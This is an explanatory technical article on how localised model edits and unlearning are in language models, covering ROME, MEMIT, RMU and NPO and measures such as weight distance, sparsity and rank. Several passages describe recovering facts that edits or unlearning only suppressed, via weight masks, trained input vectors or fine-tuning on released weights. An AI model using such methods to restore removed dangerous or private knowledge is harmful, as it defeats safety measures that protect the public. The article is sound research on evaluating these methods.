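# Measuring how localised model edits and unlearning are in language models

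## What model editing and unlearning change in a language model

Model editing and unlearning alter a trained language model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, to change one part of its behaviour while leaving the rest unchanged. Editing replaces one piece of information with another, such as the name of a former German chancellor with that of a newer one. Unlearning removes information, such as a private person's details, the text of a book, or knowledge useful to someone making a weapon. Retraining the model without the unwanted material would be the surest way to remove it, but this is far too expensive for a large model. Developers therefore adjust the existing weights, and they usually describe the adjustment as small, precise or "localised".

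A change can fit that description and still leave the old answer in the model. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes one weight matrix in one layer. They used it to insert false facts, one at a time, into GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Across 7,500 test cases, the edited model almost always gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and it did so on 96.4% of rephrased questions. On questions about similar subjects, where nothing should have changed, its score fell only from 78.1% to 75.4%.

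In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested whether the original answers could be recovered from edited models. They used three models edited with ROME or its successor MEMIT. For each combination of model and method, they learned a single mask, which is a fixed list of positions in the edited matrix to set to zero. The masks removed between 4.5% and 15.3% of the edited layer's weights. On edits that weren't used to learn the mask, the original answer became more likely than the inserted one in 68% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the method. One list of positions cannot hold the answers to a thousand unrelated questions, so those answers must have come from the remaining weights. Holmov and colleagues conclude that these edits suppress old facts without overwriting them. Their evidence covers models of 1.5 to 7 billion weights and two closely related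 methods.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Nearly all current models do this with a transformer, a network built as a stack of layers. For each token the network computes a long list of numbers, the hidden activation (or hidden state), and each layer adds something to it. In the notation of Meng and colleagues, the hidden activation $h$ after layer $l$ is

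$$h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}$$

The term $a$ comes from the layer's attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The term $m$ comes from the layer's MLP block (multilayer perceptron, also known as a feed-forward layer), which processes each token's activation separately. After the last layer, the model computes its next-token probabilities from the final hidden activation.

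Model editing and unlearning change a model's weights, which are the entries of the matrices in its attention and MLP blocks. The weights are the same for every input, while activations are the outputs those matrices produce for a particular input. Any change that editing or unlearning causes in the activations or the model's answers results from the change in weights.

MLP blocks hold about two thirds of a transformer's weights, and most work on editing treats them as the place where a model keeps its facts. The idea owes much to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. An MLP block has two matrices with a simple non-linear function $f$ between them. On the key-value view, the first matrix (the input weights, $W_K$) is a collection of keys. The block compares the incoming activation $x$ with each key and obtains a coefficient $m_i$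 for the strength of the match. Each coefficient then scales a value vector $v_i$, which is a row of the second matrix (the output weights, $W_V$), and the block outputs the sum:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m = f(W_K x)$$

A layer typically has four times as many of these pairs as the hidden activation has numbers, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

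There is fairly good evidence that keys respond to recognisable patterns in text. Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model with 4,096 key-value pairs per layer, and collected the 25 text fragments that produced the largest coefficients for each key. Graduate students who read the fragments found at least one recurring pattern for every key. For example, one key matched phrases ending in a time range, and another matched text about television programmes.

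The values fit the picture less well. In the upper layers, a value vector's top-ranked token matched the token that followed its key's best-matching fragment only about 3.5% of the time. That is thousands of times better than chance, but far below what we would expect if each vector stored one fact. A typical input also activated hundreds of key-value pairs in each layer, and in at least 68% of examples, the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual value vector. A fact is more plausibly stored as a sum over many pairs, and probably over several layers, than in a single pair. This alone makes it doubtful that changing one matrix would delete the fact.

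The formula also shows that an update can stop an answer in two ways. It can change the value vectors, which carry the content, or it can change the coefficients, so that the content stays in place but the block no longer adds it to its output. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, cite earlier work which found that current unlearning methods mostly disturb the coefficients rather than the value vectors.

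### Terms, methods and test sets

The weight update, ΔW, is the changed model's weights minus the original model's. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) likewise writes an edited matrix as the original matrix plus an update. Measures of how much a model's weights changed, or how many of them changed, all use ΔW.

In unlearning, the forget set is the examples whose influence or content the method should remove, and the retain set is the examples on which the model should behave as before. Utility is how well the model still performs on everything it was not meant to lose. A retrained reference model is trained without the forget set and serves as the standard for real removal. Benchmarks supply the forget set, which makes unlearning methods look better than they would in practice. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*,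 point out that someone who wants a model to stop reproducing a song cannot know which documents, quotations and near-copies in a trillion-token corpus the model learned the words from.

Extraction strength (ES) measures how readily a model completes a text it has memorised. For a question $x$ and a memorised answer $y$ of $|y|$ tokens,

$$\text{ES} = 1 - \frac{1}{|y|}\,\min\{k : f(x, y_{<k}) = y_{\geq k}\}$$

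where $f$ now stands for the model's output and $k$ is the number of answer tokens the experimenter supplies before the model produces the rest exactly. A model that gives a ten-token answer from the question alone scores 1. A model that needs the first seven tokens scores 0.3. (Lee and colleagues use the same formula under the name "Exact Strength".)

A few unlearning methods recur in the literature. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on the forget set to lower the probability of those texts. Gradient difference (GradDiff) does the same but also trains normally on the retain set to protect utility. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats each forget-set answer as a rejected response and lowers its probability relative to a frozen copy of the original model. SimNPO removes the frozen copy and adjusts the probability for the answer's length.

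RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), works on hidden activations rather than output probabilities. It trains the model to produce activations close to a fixed random vector on forget-set inputs. A second loss term keeps activations on retain data close to those of the original model (*Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, 2026). RMU changes only a few consecutive MLP layers, so it too leaves most of the model unchanged.

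Locate-then-edit methods identify the layers that seem to handle a fact, then edit their weights directly. ROME computes a key for the subject ("Space Needle") and a value that yields the new answer ("Paris"). It inserts the pair into one MLP output matrix with a rank-one update, which changes the matrix in a single direction. MEMIT extends this to several layers and, according to *MEMOIR* (2025), to thousands of edits.

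Three test sets appear again and again, and they do not test the same thing.

- TOFU, by Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, contains 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20. Since the authors do not exist, the fine-tuning data is the only source of the knowledge, and a retrained reference model is cheap to make.
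- WMDP consists of questions on biology, chemistry and cyber security that stand in for dangerous knowledge. Success means lower accuracy. There is no defined set of training documents to leave out, and so no retrained reference to compare with.
- CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built to test ROME, has 21,919 records. Each pairs a true fact with a false replacement, along with rephrasings of the question and questions about neighbouring subjects whose answers should stay put.

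### Four meanings of "localised"

Writers on editing and unlearning use "localised" for four different properties of an update. The update may move the model only a short distance, usually measured by the L2 distance (the square root of the summed squared weight changes). It may use few weights or few directions, measured respectively by its sparsity (the share of weights it leaves unchanged) and its rank. It may change the weights that actually store the target, which *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset et al., 2026) calls localisation precision. Or it may have no unintended effects on behaviour, which is called specificity.

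The number of weights changed and the L2 distance between the old and new weights can disagree about which of two changes is more local. In an invented example, a model with a billion weights correctly places a certain clock tower in York, and an engineer makes it answer "Leeds" by adding 1.0 to each of 100 weights in a late layer. The edit leaves 99.99999% of the weights unchanged, and its L2 distance is √(100 × 1²) = 10. A light fine-tuning run that shifted every one of the billion weights by 0.0001 would have an L2 distance of only √(10⁹ × 10⁻⁸), or about 3.2, roughly a third of the edit's.

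Suppose that this model retrieves the tower's city in its middle layers. The engineer has then changed the wrong place, and the new weights only override the answer in a later layer. Making the same 100 changes in the right layer would give the same sparsity and L2 distance, so neither number can reveal the mistake. If the edited model also puts York Minster in Leeds, the edit has poor specificity too, which also cannot be seen from ΔW alone.

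Localised methods appeal largely because people expect these properties to be linked. As Lee and colleagues describe it, the reasoning behind localised unlearning is that finding the region that stores the target and confining the update to it should preserve the knowledge stored elsewhere. Testing whether an update's location affects its side effects in this way is difficult if a paper uses the same word for both. None of the four properties establishes whether "York" is still recoverable, meaning that it could be restored with much less effort than teaching it anew.

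### Removal and suppression

Removal means that the model has lost the target's influence. Suppression means that it no longer produces the target under ordinary questioning, although its weights still allow it to. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give removal a formal definition. Training involves chance, so they compare the whole spread of models that unlearning could produce, Θ′, with the spread that retraining on the retain set could produce, Θ_R. Unlearning succeeds approximately if

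$$\text{Dist}(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'), \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)) \leq \tau$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the probability distribution over possible models, Dist is some chosen measure of difference (in weights or in behaviour) and τ is a tolerance. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for this. On their classification gradient ascent and NPO are suppression, RMU is obfuscation, and training a model to reply "I don't know" is refusal.

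Many evaluations score an unlearning method higher the less the model's answers overlap with those it was meant to forget. A model that refuses every question therefore gets a perfect score, even though it behaves quite unlike a model retrained without the data, which would sometimes guess partly right.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports a case of suppression in a model that had unlearned some of the TOFU authors. When asked for the full name of an author born in Kuwait City on a given date, the model had largely stopped producing the answer. But when the experimenters supplied the answer sentence up to the word "is", the model filled in the correct name at a rate of about 0.9. Unlearning had mainly suppressed the sentence pattern in which the name used to appear.

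The original facts can be recovered after editing in a similar way. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) left the edited weights untouched and trained a short sequence of input vectors to place before the question. Across three models and five editing methods, these vectors restored the original model's top answer for about 80% of facts not used in training. They caution that recovering the old behaviour does not prove that the old knowledge remains intact in any particular part of the network.

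How much it matters whether information is removed or only hidden depends on why someone wanted the change. Privacy law in some places gives people a right to have their data deleted, and a phone number has not been deleted if the model still gives it when someone phrases the question well. A reference model retrained without the data is the natural standard for privacy, but it may be too lenient for dangerous knowledge. The definition of Yoon and colleagues allows a capability to stay if the retrained model would have it too, while a developer worried about weapons would want it gone regardless. The developer would need to measure how much work it takes to bring the capability back.

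The answer also depends on who holds the weights. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, ranks outcomes from behavioural suppression, the lowest, through weakened internal representations, to true forgetting. It classes most gradient-based methods as suppression. Suppression can work against people who only send ordinary questions to a model on a company's servers, where the company can also filter inputs and outputs. Once a developer releases the weights openly, those filters are gone, and anyone can apply a mask or insert trained vectors. An adversary can also fine-tune the model directly on data from the forbidden domain, as *DETER* (2026) notes.

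## Measuring how far the weights moved

The weight update ΔW contains one number for every weight in the model, and a distance condenses all of them into a single figure. Researchers mostly use three distances. If $\delta_i$ is the change in weight $i$, they are

$$\|\Delta W\|_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\Delta W\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\Delta W\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

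The L1 distance adds up the sizes of the changes, so many tiny changes can outweigh a few large ones. The L2 distance squares each change first, which gives large changes more influence. One weight that moves by 10 counts as much as a hundred weights that each move by 1. For a single matrix, papers on editing often call the L2 distance the Frobenius norm. The largest-entry distance counts only the biggest change.

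A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries. One engineer might add 0.001 to every entry, while another might add 4.096 to only one.

| Distance | 0.001 added to every entry | 4.096 added to one entry |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 16,777 | 4.096 |
| L2 | 4.096 | 4.096 |
| Largest entry | 0.001 | 4.096 |

The L2 distances are identical, while each of the other two differs by a factor of 4,096. The first change shifts all 4,096 outputs of the matrix by the same small multiple of the summed inputs, and the second makes one output depend much more on one input. These are the two extremes for a matrix of this size, since its L1 distance is always between 1 and 4,096 times its L2 distance. Reporting both L1 and L2 gives a rough idea of how widely an update spreads.

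### Relative distance and layer profiles

Whether 4.096 is a lot depends on how large the weights were to begin with. The relative L2 distance divides by the norm of the original weights $W_0$, which is their own L2 distance from zero:

$$r = \frac{\|\Delta W\|_2}{\|W_0\|_2}$$

If the original entries had a typical size of 0.02, the norm of the matrix would be about 82, and both engineers would have moved it by 5%. A per-layer profile computes $r$ separately for each layer and plots the results in order, which shows where the update is concentrated. A layer with small original weights can stand out after a modest change because the denominator of $r$ is small. Averaging $r$ over the matrices in a block also counts small and large matrices equally.

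A zero in the profile means that a layer's weights didn't change, but its activations may still have changed. Gupta, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing*, made 2,000 ROME edits to layer 17 of GPT-2 XL. The hidden activations at layer 40, an unedited layer, shrank to roughly half their original length.

### Why raw distances do not compare across models

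Raw distances grow with the number of weights. If every weight moves by 0.001, a model with four times as many weights has four times the L1 distance and twice the L2 distance, even though the change is no less local.

Relative distances also depend on which layers the experimenter counts. Suppose a model consists of 100 matrices with equal norms, and an edit moves one of them by half its norm. The relative distance is 50% for that matrix and 5% for the whole model. Both figures are correct, but the edit looks ten times larger in a paper that reports the first.

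A less obvious problem is that different weights can compute exactly the same function. An attention block decides which earlier tokens to draw on by multiplying the outputs of a query matrix with those of a key matrix. Kim (2026) points out in *Same Function, Different Trajectory* that doubling the query matrix and halving the key matrix leaves every prediction unchanged, yet the relative distance is 100% for the query matrix and 50% for the key matrix. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) gives similar rescalings for the value and output matrices of attention and for the MLP blocks of Llama-style models. The MLP blocks of GPT-2 don't allow this rescaling, because the output of their non-linear function doesn't scale in proportion to its input.

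This matters mainly when two methods start from different models, since methods that start from the same model are unlikely to rescale its matrices in this way. If one model's query weights are twice as large as another's and its key weights half as large, equivalent updates will move the weights by different raw distances. Dividing each matrix's distance by that matrix's original norm removes the discrepancy, but dividing the total distance by the norm of the whole model does not.

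A retrained reference model is even harder to compare with, because separate training runs can learn similar neurons in a different order. Reordering neurons doesn't change the function a network computes, but it can produce a very large distance between the weights. Some researchers therefore reorder one network's neurons to match the other's before comparing them, as Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) did with image classifiers in *BUMP*.

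Rescaling can still affect later training. Kim rescaled matrix pairs in a partly trained model with 124 million weights, which barely changed its loss, and then resumed training. The rescaled model finished with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) 3.78 points higher than the control's. Two models can therefore behave almost identically but respond differently to further training, which could affect a relearning test that compares them.

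### Linear mode connectivity

A distance gives the length of the straight line between two sets of weights, but no information about the models that lie along it. To examine those, an experimenter mixes the original weights $\theta_0$ with the changed weights $\theta_1$ in varying proportions and measures the loss $L$ of each mixture:

$$\theta(t) = (1-t)\,\theta_0 + t\,\theta_1, \qquad 0 \leq t \leq 1$$

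The loss barrier is the highest loss on the line minus the average loss of its two ends:

$$B = \max_{t}\, L(\theta(t)) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(L(\theta_0) + L(\theta_1)\big)$$

Two models are linearly mode connected if the barrier is close to zero. The term comes from *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), which applied the test to two copies of a network trained on the same data in different orders.

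The formula assumes that both models have about the same loss, but unlearning is meant to raise the loss on the forget set. If that loss rises steadily from 1 in the original model to 5 in the unlearned one, the formula gives a barrier of 2 even though there is no bump. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, instead compare the loss of each mixture with the corresponding point on a straight line between the two end losses. They count a loss above that line as a barrier on the retain set, and a loss below it as a barrier on the forget set, where it would mean that forgotten material had come back partway along.

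They applied these definitions mainly to pairs of unlearned models, but they also interpolated between original and unlearned models on MUSE, a benchmark built from books and news articles. As the weights moved toward the unlearned model, the model first lost its ability to reproduce text verbatim and deeper forgetting came only later, so the amount of unlearning was not proportional to the distance moved.

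Models on a path without barriers can still differ in important ways. Cheng and Amiri connected two models that had unlearned news articles with RMU. Along the path, scores for forgetting and for retained knowledge stayed nearly constant, while a privacy-leakage score, ideally zero, swung between −100 and +100.

The rescaling problem also affects the test. Doubling a model's query matrix and halving its key matrix produces a copy that computes exactly the same thing. Halfway between the model and this copy, the query matrix is 1.5 times its original size and the key matrix is 0.75 times. Their product is then 12.5% too large, so the midpoint computes something slightly different from both models.

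### A layer profile of three detoxification methods

Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, used a layer profile to compare three ways of making a model less toxic. Their method, REPO, trains on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations of the same prompt. It adjusts the model until a small classifier at the last transformer block can't tell the two apart from their hidden activations. A second loss term keeps the model's predictions on harmless text close to the original. The other two methods were NPO and direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model to give the harmless continuation a higher probability relative to the toxic one.

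All three methods changed the later blocks more than the earlier ones. REPO's relative L2 distances were well above those of NPO and DPO, and most of the gap was in the middle-to-final blocks. Sepahvand and colleagues attribute this to the classifier, which acts directly at the end of the network. They also connect the larger distances with REPO's greater resistance to relearning, which is a separate question from where the weights moved.

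Their explanation is plausible, but the training settings could account for part of the gap. REPO's learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was twice that of the other two methods on GPT-2 Small and five times theirs on GPT-2 Medium. On Gemma-2B it was five times DPO's and ten times NPO's. All methods trained for the same number of epochs, and only NPO and DPO had a cap on the size of their gradients. We would expect REPO to move the weights further with these settings even if its objective had no special effect on the later blocks. A comparison at matched learning rates would help settle this.

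The profile is also slightly at odds with another of their measurements. For the 2,000 neurons most closely aligned with toxicity, they compared the direction of each key and value vector before and after training. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, stayed very close to 1 for every method. Both findings can be true, partly because cosine similarity is insensitive to small changes. Two vectors of equal length with a similarity of 0.99 are about 14% apart in relative L2 distance. But a tall bar in the profile doesn't show that the weights most involved in toxicity changed direction much.

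### Norm growth when edits accumulate

Some of the largest recorded movements come from sequential editing, in which a developer makes one edit after another to the same model. Papers on sequential editing usually report how much the norm of the edited matrix grows, $\|W_n\| / \|W_0\|$ after $n$ edits, rather than how far the matrix moves. Growth puts a lower limit on distance, since a matrix whose norm has risen tenfold must have moved by at least nine times its original norm. But a matrix can also move far without its norm growing. For example, flipping the sign of every weight moves a matrix by twice its norm and leaves the norm unchanged.

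Gupta, Fang and colleagues made 2,000 sequential edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with four methods, including ROME and MEMIT. The norm of the edited matrices rose in every case, while the rest of the model stayed unchanged. They also found that norms rose in Llama-2 models after continued pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning, but in all the matrices rather than just a few.

Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, measured weight norms and block outputs in Llama-3-8B after 10,000 edits to layers 4 to 8. MEMIT increased the norms of the edited matrices to more than 10 times their original values. AlphaEdit, a later method that restricts updates to directions meant to spare other knowledge, roughly doubled them. Every block adds its output to the same hidden activation, so a block with larger weights can dominate the sum,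 which is partly why the edits succeed. Before editing, the MLP block in layer 8 contributed about 1% of the summed norms of all the blocks' outputs. Afterwards its share was 7% with AlphaEdit and almost 40% with MEMIT, and MEMIT's edited layers together accounted for 85%.

The growth feeds on itself, according to Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*. A ROME-style edit changes the output of a matrix for one key $k$ from $v_{\text{old}}$ to $v_{\text{new}}$. In the simplest version of the method, which leaves the output for all perpendicular keys unchanged, the size of the update and the new norm are

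$$\|\Delta W_n\|_2 = \frac{\|v_{\text{new}} - v_{\text{old}}\|}{\|k\|}, \qquad \|W_n\|^2 = \|W_{n-1}\|^2 + \frac{\|v_{\text{new}}\|^2 - \|v_{\text{old}}\|^2}{\|k\|^2}$$

The norm therefore grows whenever the new value vector is longer than the old one. Liu and colleagues found that the new vector is usually longer, and that the difference widens as the norm grows, because the editor computes each new value on a model whose weights earlier edits have already enlarged. They observed the resulting nearly exponential growth with MEMIT on both Llama-3 and GPT-J.

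How large the growth appears depends on the norm. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracked one matrix in GPT-J over 10,000 MEMIT edits. The matrix's L2 norm rose from 105.5 to 20,947, a factor of almost 200, but its L1 norm rose by a factor of only 5.7. The matrix has about 67 million weights. If they had all ended with the same magnitude, the final L1 norm would imply an L2 norm of about 480, so a small share of very large weights must account for most of the L2 growth. *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (2025) tracks the L1 norm under ROME edits, so its curves are not comparable with those of papers that use L2.

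Limiting this growth helps, which is fairly good evidence that the growth does harm. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues added a penalty on the squared L2 distance from the original weights to MEMIT's objective. After 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, a combined score for edit success, rephrased questions and unaffected neighbouring facts was 71.9 with the penalty and 50.1 without it. Liu and colleagues instead rescaled each new value vector to a fixed length, which delayed MEMIT's collapse on the same model from about 400 edits to about 1,500.

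Size may not be the whole cause, though. Zhang and colleagues placed no limit on the size of the updates and only removed the parts that interfered with the strongest directions of the original matrix. The GPT-J matrix then had a final L2 norm of 163 instead of 20,947, and the edits held up much better. Since their fix reduced both the growth and the interference, we can't tell from this result which of the two did the damage.

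### Equal distances with unequal effects

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the direction of a weight change matters when its size is held constant. They decomposed the MLP matrices of Llama-3-8B into pairs of input and output directions, ranked the pairs by how strongly the matrix amplifies them, and divided them into ten groups. They then added random perturbations of the same L2 norm to one group at a time. Perturbing the strongest groups sharply reduced the model's performance on language-understanding tasks, while perturbing the weakest had little or no effect.

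Kiss and colleagues measured the distance between the weights of two separately trained image classifiers, after matching up their neurons, and moved the weights of one equally far in a random direction. Its accuracy hardly changed, and fell sharply only along a line five times as long. Moving the weights a long way can therefore leave a network's behaviour nearly intact, at least in small image models.

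For editing and unlearning, the more serious gap is that a distance is the same whether or not the update changed the right weights, as in the clock-tower example. Replacing REPO's update in each matrix with random noise of the same L2 norm would give exactly the same layer profile, but there would be no reason to expect the model to become less toxic. To find out whether the weights that moved matter to the target, an experimenter has to test the model's behaviour or know beforehand which weights store the target.

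## Measuring how many weights and directions an update uses

The two engineers in the last section moved a matrix by the same L2 distance, but one changed every weight and the other changed a single weight. Sparsity measures how many weights an update changes, while rank measures the number of independent directions in which it acts. An update can change very few weights and still act in every direction, or change every weight and act in only one direction, although papers often treat sparse and low-rank updates as two versions of the same small change.

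### Sparsity and its threshold

For a model with $n$ weights, the sparsity of an update is

$$\text{sparsity} = 1 - \frac{\|\Delta W\|_0}{n}$$

where $\|\Delta W\|_0$ is the number of non-zero entries in ΔW. Ordinary fine-tuning nudges nearly every weight a little, so experimenters usually count a weight as changed only if it moved by more than some threshold.

The threshold for counting a weight as changed can greatly affect the result. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared released models before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers (they also include preference methods such as DPO). With a threshold of 0.00001, between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights in their main comparison counted as unchanged. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given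 answers, only 6% to 15% did. Their appendix repeats the count with a threshold a thousand times smaller. The unchanged share then falls from 96.0% to 71.8% for one model, so the changed share rises from 4% to 28%. For another model, the unchanged share falls from 80.8% to 52.5%, and for a third it hardly changes.

A fixed threshold suits these models badly because they store their weights in BF16, a 16-bit number format in which the gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number. Near 0.02 the gap is about 0.00012, but for weights below about 0.002 it is less than 0.00001. A small weight can therefore move to the next available value and still count as unchanged. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, use a relative test instead, which treats a weight $w$ and its later value $\hat{w}$ as the same if

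$$|\hat{w} - w| \leq 0.001 \cdot \max(|w|, |\hat{w}|)$$

In BF16 this means checking whether the two stored values are identical. On a newer set of models, they found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning still leaves more weights unchanged, but some of its updates change a much larger share of weights than the earlier figures implied.

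### Changes lost to rounding

Rounding also hides small weight changes. Training software usually keeps a precise 32-bit copy of the weights (FP32) and rounds it to BF16 when the model runs. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026), a change must exceed roughly 1/256 of a weight's size to alter its BF16 value. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008. At a typical learning rate for reinforcement learning, one training step moves a weight by about 0.000003, so the BF16 value would change only after about 25 steps in the same direction. In the paper's experiments, about 99% of the BF16 weights stayed the same from one step to the next, even though about 99% of weights received a non-zero gradient.

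*SparseRL-Sync* (2026) shows how much the number format can affect the share of weights that stay the same after an update. In one reinforcement-learning run on a model with 30 billion weights, only 0.54% of the weights were unchanged in FP32, compared with 99.93% in FP8, a coarser 8-bit format.

Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that about 70% of the weights in one run remained untouched throughout training. This conclusion is open to doubt because comparing BF16 checkpoints cannot distinguish a weight that never received a gradient from one whose changes were too small to register. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, the apparent sparsity largely disappeared.

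Rounding is only part of the explanation. Zhu and colleagues compared five reinforcement-learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In the block they report, 55% to 60% of the weights changed by either of two runs were changed by both, depending on the matrix. Chance would give 37% to 47%. Some weights therefore seem to receive larger changes than others.

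To test whether the remaining weights matter, Mukherjee and colleagues also repeated two training runs, freezing every weight that had not changed the first time. The new models matched or beat the originals on every reported test, and over 90% of their weights were within 0.00001 of the originals'. The tiny, hidden changes to the other weights in the original runs evidently contributed little.

The same arithmetic applies to unlearning, although none of these runs involved it. An update made with a low learning rate and few steps will look sparse in a released BF16 model even if nearly every weight changed during training. A sparsity figure therefore means little without the threshold, number format and training settings.

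### Concentration without a threshold

Two other measures avoid the threshold by giving larger changes more influence. The top-$k$ share is the fraction of the total squared change that the $k$ most-changed weights account for. If $\delta_{(1)}$ is the largest change in absolute size, $\delta_{(2)}$ the next largest and so on,

$$S_k = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \delta_{(i)}^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i^2}$$

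The participation ratio estimates how many weights take a substantial part in the update:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \delta_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i \delta_i^4}$$

If $m$ weights change by the same amount and the rest not at all, the ratio is exactly $m$.

Suppose an update adds 1.0 to each of 100 weights in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and 0.0001 to each of the others. Its sparsity is zero because every weight changed. The top 100 weights' share of the squared change (99.8%) and the participation ratio (100.3) describe the update far better, since both show that it is concentrated in about 100 weights.

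The fourth powers in the participation ratio can also make an update look more concentrated than it is. If one weight changes by 10 and 10,000 others change by 0.1 each, the single weight accounts for only half of the squared change, but the participation ratio is about 4. The squared ratio of the L1 distance to the L2 distance is another effective count, and it is about 5,100 for the same update. A plot of the top-$k$ share for many values of $k$ would show both the one large change and the many small ones.

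### Rank and stable rank

Rank treats the update as a matrix that acts on inputs. Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple pieces, its singular value decomposition:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots \geq 0$$

Each piece responds to one input direction $v_i$ and adds to the output along one direction $u_i$. The singular value $\sigma_i$ is the strength of that response. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, as are the output directions. The rank is the number of singular values above zero.

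Rank has a threshold problem of its own, because a little random noise makes every singular value non-zero. Stable rank largely avoids this by dividing the squared Frobenius norm by the square of the largest singular value:

$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\|\Delta W\|_F^2}{\sigma_1^2} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

Adding random noise of about 0.0001 to each entry of a 4,096 by 4,096 rank-one update with a singular value of 10 raises the rank from 1 to 4,096, but the stable rank only to about 1.002. The weakness of stable rank is that it depends on the largest singular value. An update with one singular value of 10 and a thousand of 1 has a stable rank of 11, although the strongest direction accounts for only 9% of the squared change.

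Sparsity and rank can give opposite results, as two updates to the same matrix show. The first is an outer product $ab^\top$, which multiplies each entry of a column vector $a$ by each entry of a row vector $b^\top$. The second adds the same number to every entry on the matrix's diagonal. In the table, every entry of $a$ and $b$ is 1 or −1.

| Measure | Outer product | Diagonal update |
|---|---|---|
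| Weights changed | 16,777,216 (100%) | 4,096 (0.024%) |
| Participation ratio | 16,777,216 | 4,096 |
| Rank | 1 | 4,096 |
| Stable rank | 1 | 4,096 |

For an input $x$, the outer product changes the output by $a(b^\top x)$. This change always points along $a$ and is zero when $x$ is perpendicular to $b$. The diagonal update changes the output for every non-zero input. If "localised" means that the matrix should give the same output as before for most inputs, the outer product may be the more local of the two, even though it changes every weight.

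### Why a ROME edit has rank one

ROME edits an MLP block's output matrix $W$. Meng and colleagues call the block's whole list of coefficients the key $k$ and the resulting output the value $v$, so $Wk = v$. Geva and colleagues instead use "key" for a row of the block's first matrix. ROME takes three steps to make a model place the Space Needle in Paris.

1. It finds the key. The model reads "Space Needle" after a variety of short texts, and ROME averages the coefficients at the subject's last token to get $k_*$.
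2. It finds the value. Gradient descent searches for an output vector $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the block's output at that token. A penalty discourages changes to what the model takes the Space Needle to be.
3. It finds the smallest disturbance that links the two. The new matrix must turn $k_*$ into $v_*$ exactly, while its outputs for ordinary keys change as little as possible.

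If the columns of $K$ are the ordinary keys, the third step is the problem

$$\min_{\Delta W} \|\Delta W K\|_F^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad (W + \Delta W)k_* = v_*$$

Let $C = KK^\top$, which is the covariance of the keys without subtracting their mean. ROME estimates it from Wikipedia text. Setting the derivative to zero, with a vector of multipliers $\lambda$ for the constraint, gives

$$\Delta W\, C = \lambda k_*^\top, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta W = \lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top$$

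The constraint requires $\Delta W k_* = v_* - Wk_*$, which fixes $\lambda$. The update is therefore

$$\Delta W = \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

This is a column vector times a row vector, so its rank is 1. The column is ROME's target change in the output, and the row determines which inputs trigger it. Any other key $k$ receives the same change, scaled by $k^\top C^{-1}k_* / k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*$. The edit therefore also affects subjects whose keys resemble the Space Needle's key under this weighting.

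If $C$ were the identity matrix, the formula would reduce to the simplest version of the method from the last section, whose update has the smallest L2 distance of any that satisfies the constraint. With a realistic $C$, the distance is usually larger, but the update disturbs the model's processing of ordinary text less.

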